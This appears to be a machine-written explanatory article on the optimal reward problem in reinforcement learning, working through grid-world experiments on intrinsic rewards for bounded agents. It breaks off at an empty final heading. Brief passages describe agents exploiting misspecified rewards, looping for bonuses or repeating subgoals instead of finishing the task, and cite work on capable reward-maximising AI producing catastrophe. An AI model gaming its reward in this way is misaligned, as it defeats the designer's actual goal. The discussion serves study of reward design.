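# The optimal reward problem: intrinsic rewards designed for bounded agents

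## Rewards, learned values and limited agents

The optimal reward problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn good behaviour from a numerical signal of success. A designer judges the agent's behaviour by some measure, here called the designer's objective. The designer also gives the agent a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximise as it learns. The optimal reward problem is to choose the reward that leads a given agent to the best expected score on the designer's objective.

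*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) reported simulations in which agents did better with other rewards than with the designer's objective as their reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who wrote it, were partly interested in animals. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, but no animal learns from a count of its descendants. It learns from tastes, pains and pleasures, which raises the question of why it has those and not others. The work also bears on whether a mind shaped to reach one end will come to value the means for their own sake.

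### A thirsty animal on a grid

One of the 2009 simulations is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. An animal lives on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another for its whole life. At each time step, the animal can try to move north, south, east or west, or it can eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the animal is not thirsty. A meal relieves hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each later step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The designer's objective counts the steps on which the animal is not hungry, which amounts to counting meals but not drinks.

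The agent is the part of this world that learns and decides, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. Here the state consists of the animal's column and row, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible states. The state leaves out the positions of the food and the water, so the animal has to learn them from experience. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An onlooker could immediately write down a good policy for this animal, which is to walk to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to walk to the food and eat.

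After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In a simple case, it is 1 for a meal and 0 for everything else. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and most methods weight future rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later counts γ^k as much as the same reward now. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a meal ten steps away counts for about 0.90 and a meal a hundred steps away for about 0.37. The discount applies only to the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe a related simulation and stress that the designer's score is the undiscounted total of food eaten, whatever discount the agent uses in learning.

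### How drinking acquires a value

Since a drink earns no reward, an animal guided only by the reward it receives at each step would have no reason to drink. An animal can learn to drink by using a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a state or an action.

The simulated animals learn their values by Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. With 144 states and six actions the table has 864 entries, all of them close to zero at birth. After each step the agent changes one entry:

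Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is over all the actions b available there. The learning rate α sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it acts at random. Without those random actions, it might settle into a routine before it ever found the food.

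With α = 0.5, which is high but keeps the numbers readable, the animal's entry for eating in that state rises from 0 to 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 × 0) = 0.5 the first time it eats. The next time it steps onto the food square, hungry but not thirsty, it receives no reward for the step, but it arrives in a state whose best entry is 0.5. The entry for that step therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.25. In this way value spreads back from the food, one square at a time, until it reaches the water. If the best entry for standing at the water without thirst has reached 0.60, and the entry for drinking there when thirsty is 0.20, then drinking doubles the second entry to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.60), or about 0.40, even though the animal receives no reward for that step.

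The table converges to the true optimal values if the agent has endless experience of every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No animal has endless experience, and until the value has propagated all the way back, the creature at the water has little to guide it.

### Planning to a fixed depth

An agent can also look ahead instead of waiting for values to accumulate. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) defines a planner that looks ahead to depth d. The planner first builds a model of its surroundings by counting what happened each time it took action a in state s, and calculating the share of those times that ended in state s′. It then scores its actions as follows.

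- At depth 0 every action scores zero. The agent breaks ties by chance, so it acts at random.
- At depth 1 an action scores the reward that the agent expects from it immediately, and the agent takes whatever pays most on the spot.
- At depth d an action scores its immediate reward plus γ times the best score at depth d − 1 in the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow.

The thirsty animal is at the water, five moves from the food, with a perfect model of the world and a reward only for eating. If every move succeeds and thirst does not return on the way, the animal needs seven actions to get the reward, because it must drink, make five moves and then eat. A planner of depth 7 gives drinking a score of 0.99^6, about 0.94, and every other action zero, so the animal drinks. Even with a perfect model, a planner of depth 6 does not look far enough ahead to reach the meal,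 so it gives drinking a score of zero, the same as walking into a wall, and the animal chooses between them at random.

Sorg and colleagues call an agent bounded if its lifetime, planning depth, perception, model or learning method keeps it from behaving optimally. A short life or poor senses would do the same harm to the Q-learner. For example, if the animal could not feel its thirst, it would sometimes be able to eat and sometimes not, even on the same square and with the same hunger, and nothing in its state would explain the difference.

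### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists had terms for much of this before computer scientists did. A primary reward is one that evolution has built into an animal because it bears on survival and reproduction, such as the taste of nourishing food. A secondary reward becomes rewarding during the animal's lifetime because it predicts a primary one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues match these terms to those of computer science. A learning program's reward function corresponds to primary reward, and its value function is the basis of secondary reward. So for an animal whose only built-in reward is for meals, water is a secondary reward.

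The psychologist Clark Hull built an influential theory of motivation on this distinction. In his account, a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, drive all behaviour, and anything else motivates an animal only because it has been associated with the relief of one of those needs. Curiosity was hard to explain this way. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward, and he argued that they must have a drive to manipulate things. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

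In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, while extrinsic motivation means doing it for a specific result. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected the Hullian argument that exploring is only a secondary reward, which animals learn to value because it tends to lead to food. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. Second, a secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding even when no primary reward follows.

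The second reason is stronger, because "not much opportunity" still leaves some room for very fast learning. In Q-learning, if the food disappears from the grid for good and the entries for the walk towards it have sunk to zero, each further drink halves the entry for drinking, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10, and after five drinks it is close to 0.01. If the animal instead has a built-in reward of 0.05 for each drink, the entry still falls, but never below 0.05, because that part of it never depended on the food. The evidence that Singh and colleagues review suggests that exploration in animals is like drinking with the built-in reward, in that its value does not fade to zero.

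They therefore class intrinsic rewards as primary, meaning built in from the start of life. In their view, evolution made exploring and playing pleasurable because these behaviours helped ancestors to reproduce. An intrinsic reward can also create secondary rewards. If a certain sound regularly comes before the chance to explore, the sound becomes attractive, just as a dinner bell does.

There is no mathematical difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Barto and colleagues conclude that rewards lie on a continuum, from those for behaviour that directly affects evolutionary success to those for behaviour that affects it only through a long, indirect chain of effects. On the grid, a reward for eating would be at the direct end, a reward for drinking a little further along, and a reward for visiting new squares further still.

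### Why all reward arises inside

Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards cannot be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the agent, though the usual textbook diagram of an environment sending rewards to an agent can suggest otherwise. In the technical sense, a reward is a signal that drives learning rather than an object such as a piece of food, and in an animal the brain produces that signal. Barto and colleagues point out that a food signal depends on how full the animal already is as well as on the food. Curiosity also depends on both internal and external conditions. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program whenever its predictions improved, rather than whenever they were right. Such a signal depends both on events outside the program and on the state of its predictor.

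Singh and colleagues therefore redraw the diagram with the environment split into an external part, the world beyond the skin, and an internal part, which includes the muscles and the machinery that computes reward. The agent is only the part that learns and decides. It receives reward from the internal environment and cannot set that reward at will, even though the agent and the internal environment are in the same body. A robot has the same arrangement, with a reward program in place of the brain's circuits. Someone or some process has to determine what the reward machinery computes, and the optimal reward problem concerns that choice.

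### Means and ends

Philosophers draw a related distinction between instrumental and terminal value. A state has instrumental value for an agent if its worth depends entirely on what it leads to, and terminal value if it has worth apart from that. Barto and colleagues come close to the idea of terminal value when they describe intrinsic motivation as what makes us do something "for its own sake".

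In the animal with a reward for meals only, drinking has instrumental value. The 0.40 in its table is only a forecast of meals, and it disappears when the meals do. If the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for each drink, drinking has value in the agent's calculations even where there is no food. This is the closest the formalism comes to terminal value. The designer may care about drinking only because it leads to eating, so the same drink can be a means for the designer and, in this thin sense, an end for the agent. The grid example doesn't settle whether a number in a reward function should count as something the agent values.

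### Rewarding the designer's own objective

A designer who wants meals would ordinarily reward the agent for meals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes it as typical for designers to give the agent their own reward, and Sorg and colleagues remark that people seldom ask whether the agent's reward should be the same as the designer's. They call a reward that copies the designer's objective "confounded"; a plainer name is an objective-only reward. They still see value in the practice, which is a powerful and simple constraint on design. A designer who gives it up has to choose the agent's reward separately.

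Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, supply a reason for it. In their view the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, and how to achieve it is for the agent to learn. Their example is a chess program, which should earn reward for winning and none for taking pieces or controlling the centre. If taking pieces paid, the program might learn to take them and lose the game. The thirsty animal runs the same risk, since with a large enough reward for drinking it would stay at the water and never go to eat. Sutton and Barto would have the designer put helpful hints into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, where later learning can correct them. (One restricted kind of added reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.)

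This is good advice for an agent that can work out how to reach the goal. The planner that looks six steps ahead cannot, and a reward for meals gives it no reason to prefer drinking to hitting the wall. In their final chapter's section on designing reward signals, Sutton and Barto accept that an agent with limited time, information or computing power may get closer to its designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one.

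## What the optimal reward problem asks

A designer who gives up the objective-only reward needs another way to tell good agent rewards from bad ones. In 2009 Singh and colleagues proposed that the designer build a reward into the agent, run the agent for its lifetime in an environment it might face, and score that lifetime on the designer's objective.

### The definition

In the 2010 version by Singh and colleagues, with M for the environment, the optimal reward r* is

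r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{M ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

The thirsty animal can illustrate each symbol.

- A is the agent, including its learning method, its memory and its senses, but without a reward.
- R is the permitted space, the set of rewards the designer may choose from. For the animal, a reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A reward for standing in a particular corner is not available.
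- P is the environment distribution, and M ∼ P is one environment drawn from it. Food and water occupy two different corners, chosen at random and then fixed for life, which makes twelve possible environments.
- A(r) is the agent with reward r built in, and h is its history, the complete record of what it observed and did in M. Chance affects both the animal's actions and its world, so the same animal in the same environment can produce many different histories.
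- F is the designer's objective, which turns each history into one number. For the animal, that is the number of steps without hunger.
- Each 𝔼 is an average, the inner one over histories and the outer one over environments. The arg max picks the reward for which the resulting average is highest.

A designer can estimate the averages by brute force. For each candidate reward, Singh and colleagues sampled many environments. In each one, they reset the animal's table of values, simulated a whole life and recorded the score, and then they averaged the scores. They repeated this with several learning rates and several rates of random action, and judged each candidate by its best result.

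The optimal reward problem involves two nested searches. The designer searches for a reward, and for each reward the designer tries, the animal spends a lifetime searching for good behaviour. Singh and colleagues expected the two searches to capture different features of the environments. Thirst prevents eating in all twelve, so a reward fixed before birth can take account of it. The location of the water varies, so the animal has to learn it.

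The definition places few restrictions on the reward or the environment. In the 2009 version, the reward depended on the agent's current state, and the environments had to be Markov, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The 2010 version dropped both restrictions. The reward could depend on features of everything the agent had seen and done, and the current state could omit information relevant to what happens next. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 doctoral thesis, states the definition for a single environment. This is no less general, because a designer who is unsure which of several environments the agent will face can treat them as one environment that begins by choosing among them at random.

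### Why the best reward depends on three things

A reward can be evaluated only after an agent has acted on it in some environment and the result has been judged against the designer's objective. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by describing the set of optimal rewards as a function of the agent, the environment and the designer's objective, so changing any one of them can change which rewards are optimal.

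Sorg tested this with a Q-learning agent on a small grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. The agent can eat a worm on the spot or carry it to the other corner and use it as bait. The designer counts a worm as 0.04 and a fish as 1, but the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. The agent's reward has three values, one each for eating a worm, eating a fish, and every other step. Sorg searched for the best three values separately for each lifetime, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

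For lifetimes of up to about 12,000 steps, the best reward was slightly positive for eating worms and zero for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, so the best reward was strongly positive for worms and negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. With rewards that kept the designer's ranking, fishing became the better choice only at about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had tuned a constant added to all three reward values.

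The length of the agent's life can count as part of the environment, if the food stops giving reward after a certain step, or as part of the objective, if the designer stops counting the reward then. The experiment therefore covers both. Sorg also varied how often the agent acted at random. When it did so more often, it was more likely to eat the worm on the way to the fish, and the best reward switched to favoring fishing only when the agent's life was longer.

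A reward can differ greatly from the objective and still have little effect on the score. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward reversed the designer's ranking but beat it by only a small margin. The large gains came with longer lives, when both rankings put fish first.

### Two results that follow from the definition

Let J(r) stand for the average score of the agent with reward r, and r_F for the objective-only reward. If r_F is in the permitted space, then

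J(r*) ≥ J(r_F)

because r* has the highest score of anything in the space and r_F is one of the things in it. So the optimal reward never does worse than the objective-only reward. Singh and colleagues make the presence of r_F a condition on the permitted space, so the result always holds under their definition. Sorg notes that it holds even if the agent and the designer add up rewards differently, for example if the agent discounts later rewards and the designer does not.

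This guarantee holds only on average. Suppose a new reward leads the animal to eat ten more meals in each of eleven environments and twenty fewer in the twelfth. If all twelve are equally likely, the new reward is better by 7.5 meals on average, but an animal born in the twelfth still does worse. The guarantee also assumes that the designer has found the true maximum. In practice the designer compares estimates from a limited number of simulated lives, and a reward can score highest partly by luck.

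There may also be no objective-only reward to put in the permitted space. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues also separate a designer, Alice, from a learning agent, Bob. They prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step, can express the task. In one example with two states and two actions, Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, but she doesn't mind which action goes with which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere is also optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out.

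Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward. For such a task, a designer can widen the permitted space to include rewards that depend on history, as the 2010 definition allows. If the space contains only Markov rewards, it lacks the r_F used for comparison in the proof above, so the guarantee no longer holds.

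The other result concerns an agent with no limits. When such an agent has the objective-only reward, it behaves in whatever way earns the highest expected total of that reward, and that total is the designer's score. No behaviour of any kind scores higher. With a different reward the agent would still behave in some way or other, so J(r) ≤ J(r_F) for every r in the space. Together with the first inequality, this gives

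J(r*) = J(r_F)

and the designer gains nothing by looking further. Here the agent and the designer do have to add up rewards in the same way. An agent that perfectly maximises discounted meals can still fall short of the largest undiscounted total.

Whether an agent's limits affect its performance depends on the environment. In one foraging environment that Sorg and colleagues built, the agent never had to look more than eight steps ahead to find food, so a planner of depth 8 did as well as one of infinite depth.

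It follows that if some other reward beats the objective-only reward, the agent must be limited. But a different reward can't help every limited agent. A planner of depth 0, for example, acts at random whatever its reward. Bratman and colleagues use the term weak mitigation when J(r*) is strictly greater than J(r_F), which requires only that a better reward exists. Their stricter term, strong mitigation, also takes into account the resources needed to find that reward.

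### Six kinds of agent

A designer can change an agent's reward or its "settings", which here means everything else about the agent. For example, the designer could make the agent plan further ahead or adjust its learning rate. Sorg and colleagues compare these choices by defining six agents, all judged on the designer's objective.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings with no limits |
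|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-only reward | A | B | C |
| Best permitted reward | D | E | F |

Agent A is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that uses the designer's own reward and settings chosen from experience or a little tuning. Agent E is the best agent that a designer with limited resources can build, and agent F is the best possible agent.

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options and takes none away, so the score cannot fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. B and D have no general ranking, because better settings may help more or less than a better reward.

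The paper's main conjecture is that E often does strictly better than B, which would mean that even a designer who has already found the best settings within the agent's limits can still gain by changing the reward.

The paper also conjectures that E and F do not differ, which looks like a slip for C and F. It argues that unbounded agents can maximise the designer's objective directly and so do not need a different reward. That applies to C and F, the two unbounded agents, but not to E, which is bounded. Sorg's thesis confirms this. It reprints the table without the left-hand column, relabels the remaining agents A to D, and states that B and D, which are the paper's C and F, perform equally well.

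E can still match F in particular cases. Sorg proves that a designer who can set a separate reward for every action in every state can make a planner of limited depth follow any policy. The proof assumes that the planner picks actions with probabilities that depend on their scores. But the designer then has to know or discover the right policy, and the reward amounts to a list of instructions. With a less detailed reward, a gap usually remains. In one of the foraging experiments, the agent could see food only when standing on it. The best reward helped it a great deal, but it still ate less than an agent that could remember where it had already looked.

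Finding the best settings is rarely feasible, so Sorg and colleagues compared agents of type A with agents of type D in their experiments to approximate a comparison of B with E. When D agents do better, a different reward has helped that particular agent, but the designer might have done as well by keeping the original reward and improving the settings. The 2009 simulations of Singh and colleagues come a little closer to comparing B with E, because they paired each reward, including the objective-only one, with its best learning rate and exploration rate from a short list.

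### A corridor with bonuses

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with food in cell 6. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right. Moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to eat as soon as possible. The agent is a planner of the kind Sorg and colleagues defined. It has a perfect model of the corridor and a discount factor of 0.99, and it breaks ties at random.

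With a reward for food only, a planner of depth 2 cannot see the food until it reaches cell 4. Until then both moves score zero, so it chooses between them at random. From cell 0 it moves right half the time, so it takes two steps on average to reach cell 1. Each later cell takes two steps longer on average than the one before, because the agent often moves back. Reaching cell 4 therefore takes an average of 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 steps, and reaching the food takes two more, for a total of 22.

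Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent enters cell 2 and 0.2 each time it enters cell 4. From cell 0, moving right twice is worth 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, while starting with a move to the left is worth nothing. From cell 2, going on to cell 4 is worth 0.198, while stepping out and coming back is worth 0.099. At cell 4, the food comes into view, and reaching it is worth 0.99. The agent walks straight to the food in six steps, the fewest possible, so the bonuses are an optimal reward for this planner.

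A planner of depth 3 with the same bonuses never eats. In cell 5, eating now is worth 1, while stepping back to cell 4 and then returning to eat is worth 0.2 + 0.99² × 1, or about 1.18. The planner therefore steps back, and it makes the same choice every time it returns to cell 5. Deeper planners also consider this plan, so they never eat either. With no limit on depth, the planner expects a bonus of 0.2 every second step, worth about 10 in total, and eating would end those bonuses. The planner of depth 2 eats only because its plans are too short to include collecting another bonus and then returning to eat.

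The average number of steps to the food is easy to work out for other depths. The last column shows the same corridor with smaller bonuses, 0.01 for cell 2 and 0.019 for cell 4.

| Planning depth | Food only | Bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2 | Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 1 | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | never eats | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | never eats | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | never eats | 6 |
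| 6 or more | 6 | never eats | 6 |

In the food-only column, the agent improves steadily with depth until it can see the whole corridor, after which no other reward can do better. With the larger bonuses, a perfect planner does worse than an agent that moves at random, which at least reaches the food, after 42 steps on average. A planner of depth 1 does better with the bonuses than without them, but it still wanders in cells where it can't see a bonus or the food. To stop wandering, it would need a trail of rising bonuses in every cell.

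The smaller bonuses work at every depth from 2 upwards. Stepping back from cell 5 delays the meal by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so a bonus below that amount does not make the detour worthwhile. At depth 2, however, the agent reaches the food in six steps with either pair of bonuses, so both pairs solve the optimal reward problem equally well. A designer who tests rewards only at depth 2 has no reason to prefer the smaller bonuses, but if the designer keeps the larger ones and later installs a deeper planner, the agent stops eating.

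Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result with a similar pattern for AI systems. Their agent maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, and this reward only approximates what the designer wants. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, an agent with the right amount of capability produces valuable outcomes, and a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic ones. The result is meant for worlds where competently pursuing an arbitrary goal does far more damage than acting without any information, so someone who doubts that the real world is like this need not accept the conclusion.

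The trouble also has a different source. The corridor's designer knows exactly what counts as success and adds the bonuses to help a short-sighted planner, so shrinking them is enough to fix the reward. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with designers who cannot fully state what they want. They argue that in a complex environment, a reward that stayed safe for a very capable agent would need more information about the designer's preferences than anyone could practically supply.

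## Experiments in which the best reward values a recurring step

In the corridor, the designer placed the bonuses by hand and knew where the food was. Singh and colleagues had a computer try thousands of rewards in worlds whose layout varied from one life to the next. In two of their experiments, the agent must repeat a step, drinking or opening a box, to go on eating. The designer counts only meals, but in both experiments the best reward also favored the step. A fishing experiment by Sorg also has a recurring step, but none of the permitted rewards could favor that step specifically, and the search found a different solution.

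### A penalty for thirst

The thirsty animal lived for 75,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on it. The best reward was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry on most steps, so the first row applies most of the time. Its two numbers differ by 0.04, which Singh and colleagues call the thirst penalty. The reward includes nothing for drinking itself. A drink helps by making the steps after it less bad, and since thirst stays away for about ten steps, one drink is worth roughly 0.37 after discounting, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary meal. The odd-looking 1.0 probably matters little, because it applies only when thirst returns during a meal, which happens about one time in ten.

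Singh and colleagues compared this reward with two kinds of objective-only reward. The simple kind gives a positive number when the animal is not hungry and zero otherwise. The general kind allows any two numbers, one for steps without hunger and one for steps with it, so it can penalize hunger but does not depend on thirst. Many of the 3,240 rewards did better than the best of either kind. Every reward that beat the best general one had a positive thirst penalty, and only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 were useful.

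Without a penalty, the animal has to learn the value of water from meals, which is slow when the food is far away. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reuses this world. Food and water are five steps apart in its easiest layout and, because of the walls, sixteen in its hardest. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Even if every move succeeds, an animal that has just drunk finishes a five-step walk without thirst 59 percent of the time, and a sixteen-step walk only 19 percent of the time. Many of its early trips from the water therefore end at food it cannot eat. With the penalty, drinking improves the animal's reward immediately.

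A rough calculation shows why a large penalty for thirst also fails. Suppose that an animal going back and forth between water and food eats on a tenth of its steps and is thirsty on half of them. With the best reward, it averages 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.021 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is almost never thirsty but averages a little less than −0.01, so it does better to go and eat. If the penalty is raised from 0.04 to 0.20, the reward for being hungry and thirsty becomes −0.21. The travelling animal then averages about −0.06, and the animal that stays at the water averages about −0.03. Staying is now the better policy, so the animal never eats the meals the designer wants it to eat.

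In the simulations, some rewards kept the animal free of thirst for much more of the time than the best reward did, but under those rewards it ate too rarely to score well.

People make the same mistake when they write rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the thirsty animal, and 16 of them submitted one whose best policy failed in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The best policy under that reward is to drink forever. Another participant gave 0.5 for the same state, which worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners. When they were as far apart as possible, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep thirst quenched.

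### Boxes that stay empty for half a life

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the food is in two boxes, which stand in two of the four corners, giving six possible layouts. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat only during the half-open step, because the food is live prey and escapes after that. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and once closed it normally contains food again.

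Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the two boxes. They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could score anything in that half.

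The later paper by Singh and colleagues gives the best rewards in full. In each condition, "general" means the best objective-only reward with two free parameters.

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: general | Step: best | Step: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
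| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. In the step condition, the reward is −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 in every other hungry state, so opening a box improves the reward by 0.04 for one step. This smaller incentive may be enough because for 10,000 steps the agent has no other way to improve its reward.

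During those 10,000 steps the agent is always hungry, so the general objective-only reward gives it −0.01 at every step, whatever it does. When food appears, it has to learn from the beginning that opening boxes leads to meals, and its rate of eating rises only gradually. With the best reward, the agent spends the first half of its life learning where the boxes are, how to open them and how to get around the walls. When food appears, it still has to learn that eating now works, but it already regularly visits half-open boxes, the only places where it can learn this. From step 10,000 onwards it eats at a nearly constant rate.

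Singh and colleagues describe opening empty boxes as play. In the terms they use for animals, the best reward makes this play intrinsically motivating, because the benefit to the designer's objective may come thousands of steps later.

The best reward is also higher for eating when both boxes are open. In the constant condition, opening a box and eating from it gives a total reward of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the other box is open and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if it is closed. With this reward, the agent learns to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. With the objective-only reward, it usually stays near one box and waits for it to close.

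An agent that waits at one box needs about twelve steps per meal: ten for the box to close, one to open it and one to eat. If the boxes are five steps apart and every move succeeds, an agent that alternates between them gets a meal about every nine and a half steps, including some waiting when it arrives before a box has closed. If they are sixteen steps apart, the walk alone takes longer than waiting would. Alternating was better in most layouts because Singh and colleagues, after some experiments, chose a closing probability that made it so. The search found the reward for having both boxes open, but in a world they had tuned to make a second box worth visiting.

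As with water, the incentive can be too strong. Some rewards led the agent to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward did, but the agent did not take the time to eat. Newer learning methods can have a similar problem. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that agents rewarded for picking up keys and opening doors sometimes repeated those steps instead of finishing the task.

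### A step that the reward cannot single out

Sorg's agent can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish. It has to fetch a new worm for every fish, can carry only one at a time, and has to walk around walls to reach the fish. If it eats the worm on the way, it arrives without bait. Picking up and carrying a worm is the recurring step, as drinking is for the thirsty animal.

The agent senses whether it is carrying a worm, but its reward depends only on how hungry it is. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm and famished at all other times. For each of these three levels, Sorg searched over 39 values between −1 and 1, which makes 59,319 possible rewards. None of them can reward the agent directly for carrying a worm, so it has to learn the value of carrying one from the fish that follow.

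One fish counts as much as 25 worms for the designer, and the agent can eat a worm at every step if it stays in the worms' corner. Fishing is therefore better in the long run only if the whole trip for a fish takes fewer than 25 steps. Sorg compared the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps with the best one for 26,000. With the first, the agent soon found the worms and ate them at a steady rate. With the second, it started more slowly but had the higher total by step 26,000.

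The best reward for long lives is negative for eating worms, so it protects the recurring step without rewarding it. The agent can still eat its bait by accident, because it picks one of its six actions at random on a tenth of its steps. On a ten-step walk, it would eat the bait about 15 percent of the time. If it acted at random on half its steps, that would rise to 58 percent, not counting any steps in the wrong direction. This is why more random behaviour delayed the switch to fishing.

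For lives of more than 40,000 steps, the agent with the best reward finished about 450 points, or 450 fish, ahead of the agent with the best objective-only reward, and the lead stayed about the same as lives grew longer. If the first agent had fished better once both had learned, its lead would have kept growing. The steady lead suggests that the best reward made the agent learn to fish sooner, and that afterwards the two fished about equally well.

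### What the reward holds and what the agent learns

Singh and colleagues present the first two experiments as evidence for the division of labor they expected between the search for a reward and learning within a lifetime. The best rewards favor being free of thirst and opening boxes, which help in every layout, while the agent learns the routes to the water and the boxes through its value function.

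Singh and colleagues show the policy that one animal learned, which was to walk to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. The reward gave the animal a reason to drink but didn't tell it where the water was, so it had to learn the way from experience. The food and water both happened to be on the right-hand side of the grid, and the policy was correct nearly everywhere on that side. It was mostly random on the left-hand side because the animal rarely went there.

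The division is less of a discovery than it sounds, because Singh and colleagues did not let the reward depend on location in either experiment. The search therefore could not have put a route into the reward, though doing so probably would not have helped much. Water is in a given corner in only three of the twelve environments, so an animal with a built-in reward for standing there would go to the wrong place in most of the others. This is inferred from the design of the environments, and the search did not test it.

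The argument applies only when something varies between lives. In Sorg's fishing world, the worms and the fish are in the same corners in every life, so a designer who could reward particular squares could mark the whole route in advance. The agent has to learn the route only because the permitted rewards depend on hunger alone. What a designer leaves the agent to learn therefore depends on which rewards are permitted as well as on the distribution of environments.

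*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, which also uses the thirsty animal's grid, lists three kinds of problem in which searching for a reward may be especially useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short lives. Some knowledge should stay out of the reward because environments vary, but the other two are reasons to put more into it. The agent with the empty boxes has only the reward to guide it until the food arrives, and an agent with a short life may die before it learns from experience what could have been built into its reward.

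The choice of features also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about valuing means. Singh and colleagues let the thirsty animal's reward depend on thirst, and the reward in the other world depend on the state of the boxes. The search could have given these features no effect on the reward but didn't, which is evidence that valuing the step helped. But the researchers already knew which steps mattered when they picked the features, and for the boxes they also picked the values to try after experimenting with various rewards. A search over hundreds of irrelevant features would be a harder test. Sorg's space of permitted rewards left out the relevant feature, and the best reward in it gave no value to the step.

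### How a small charge for hunger makes an agent explore

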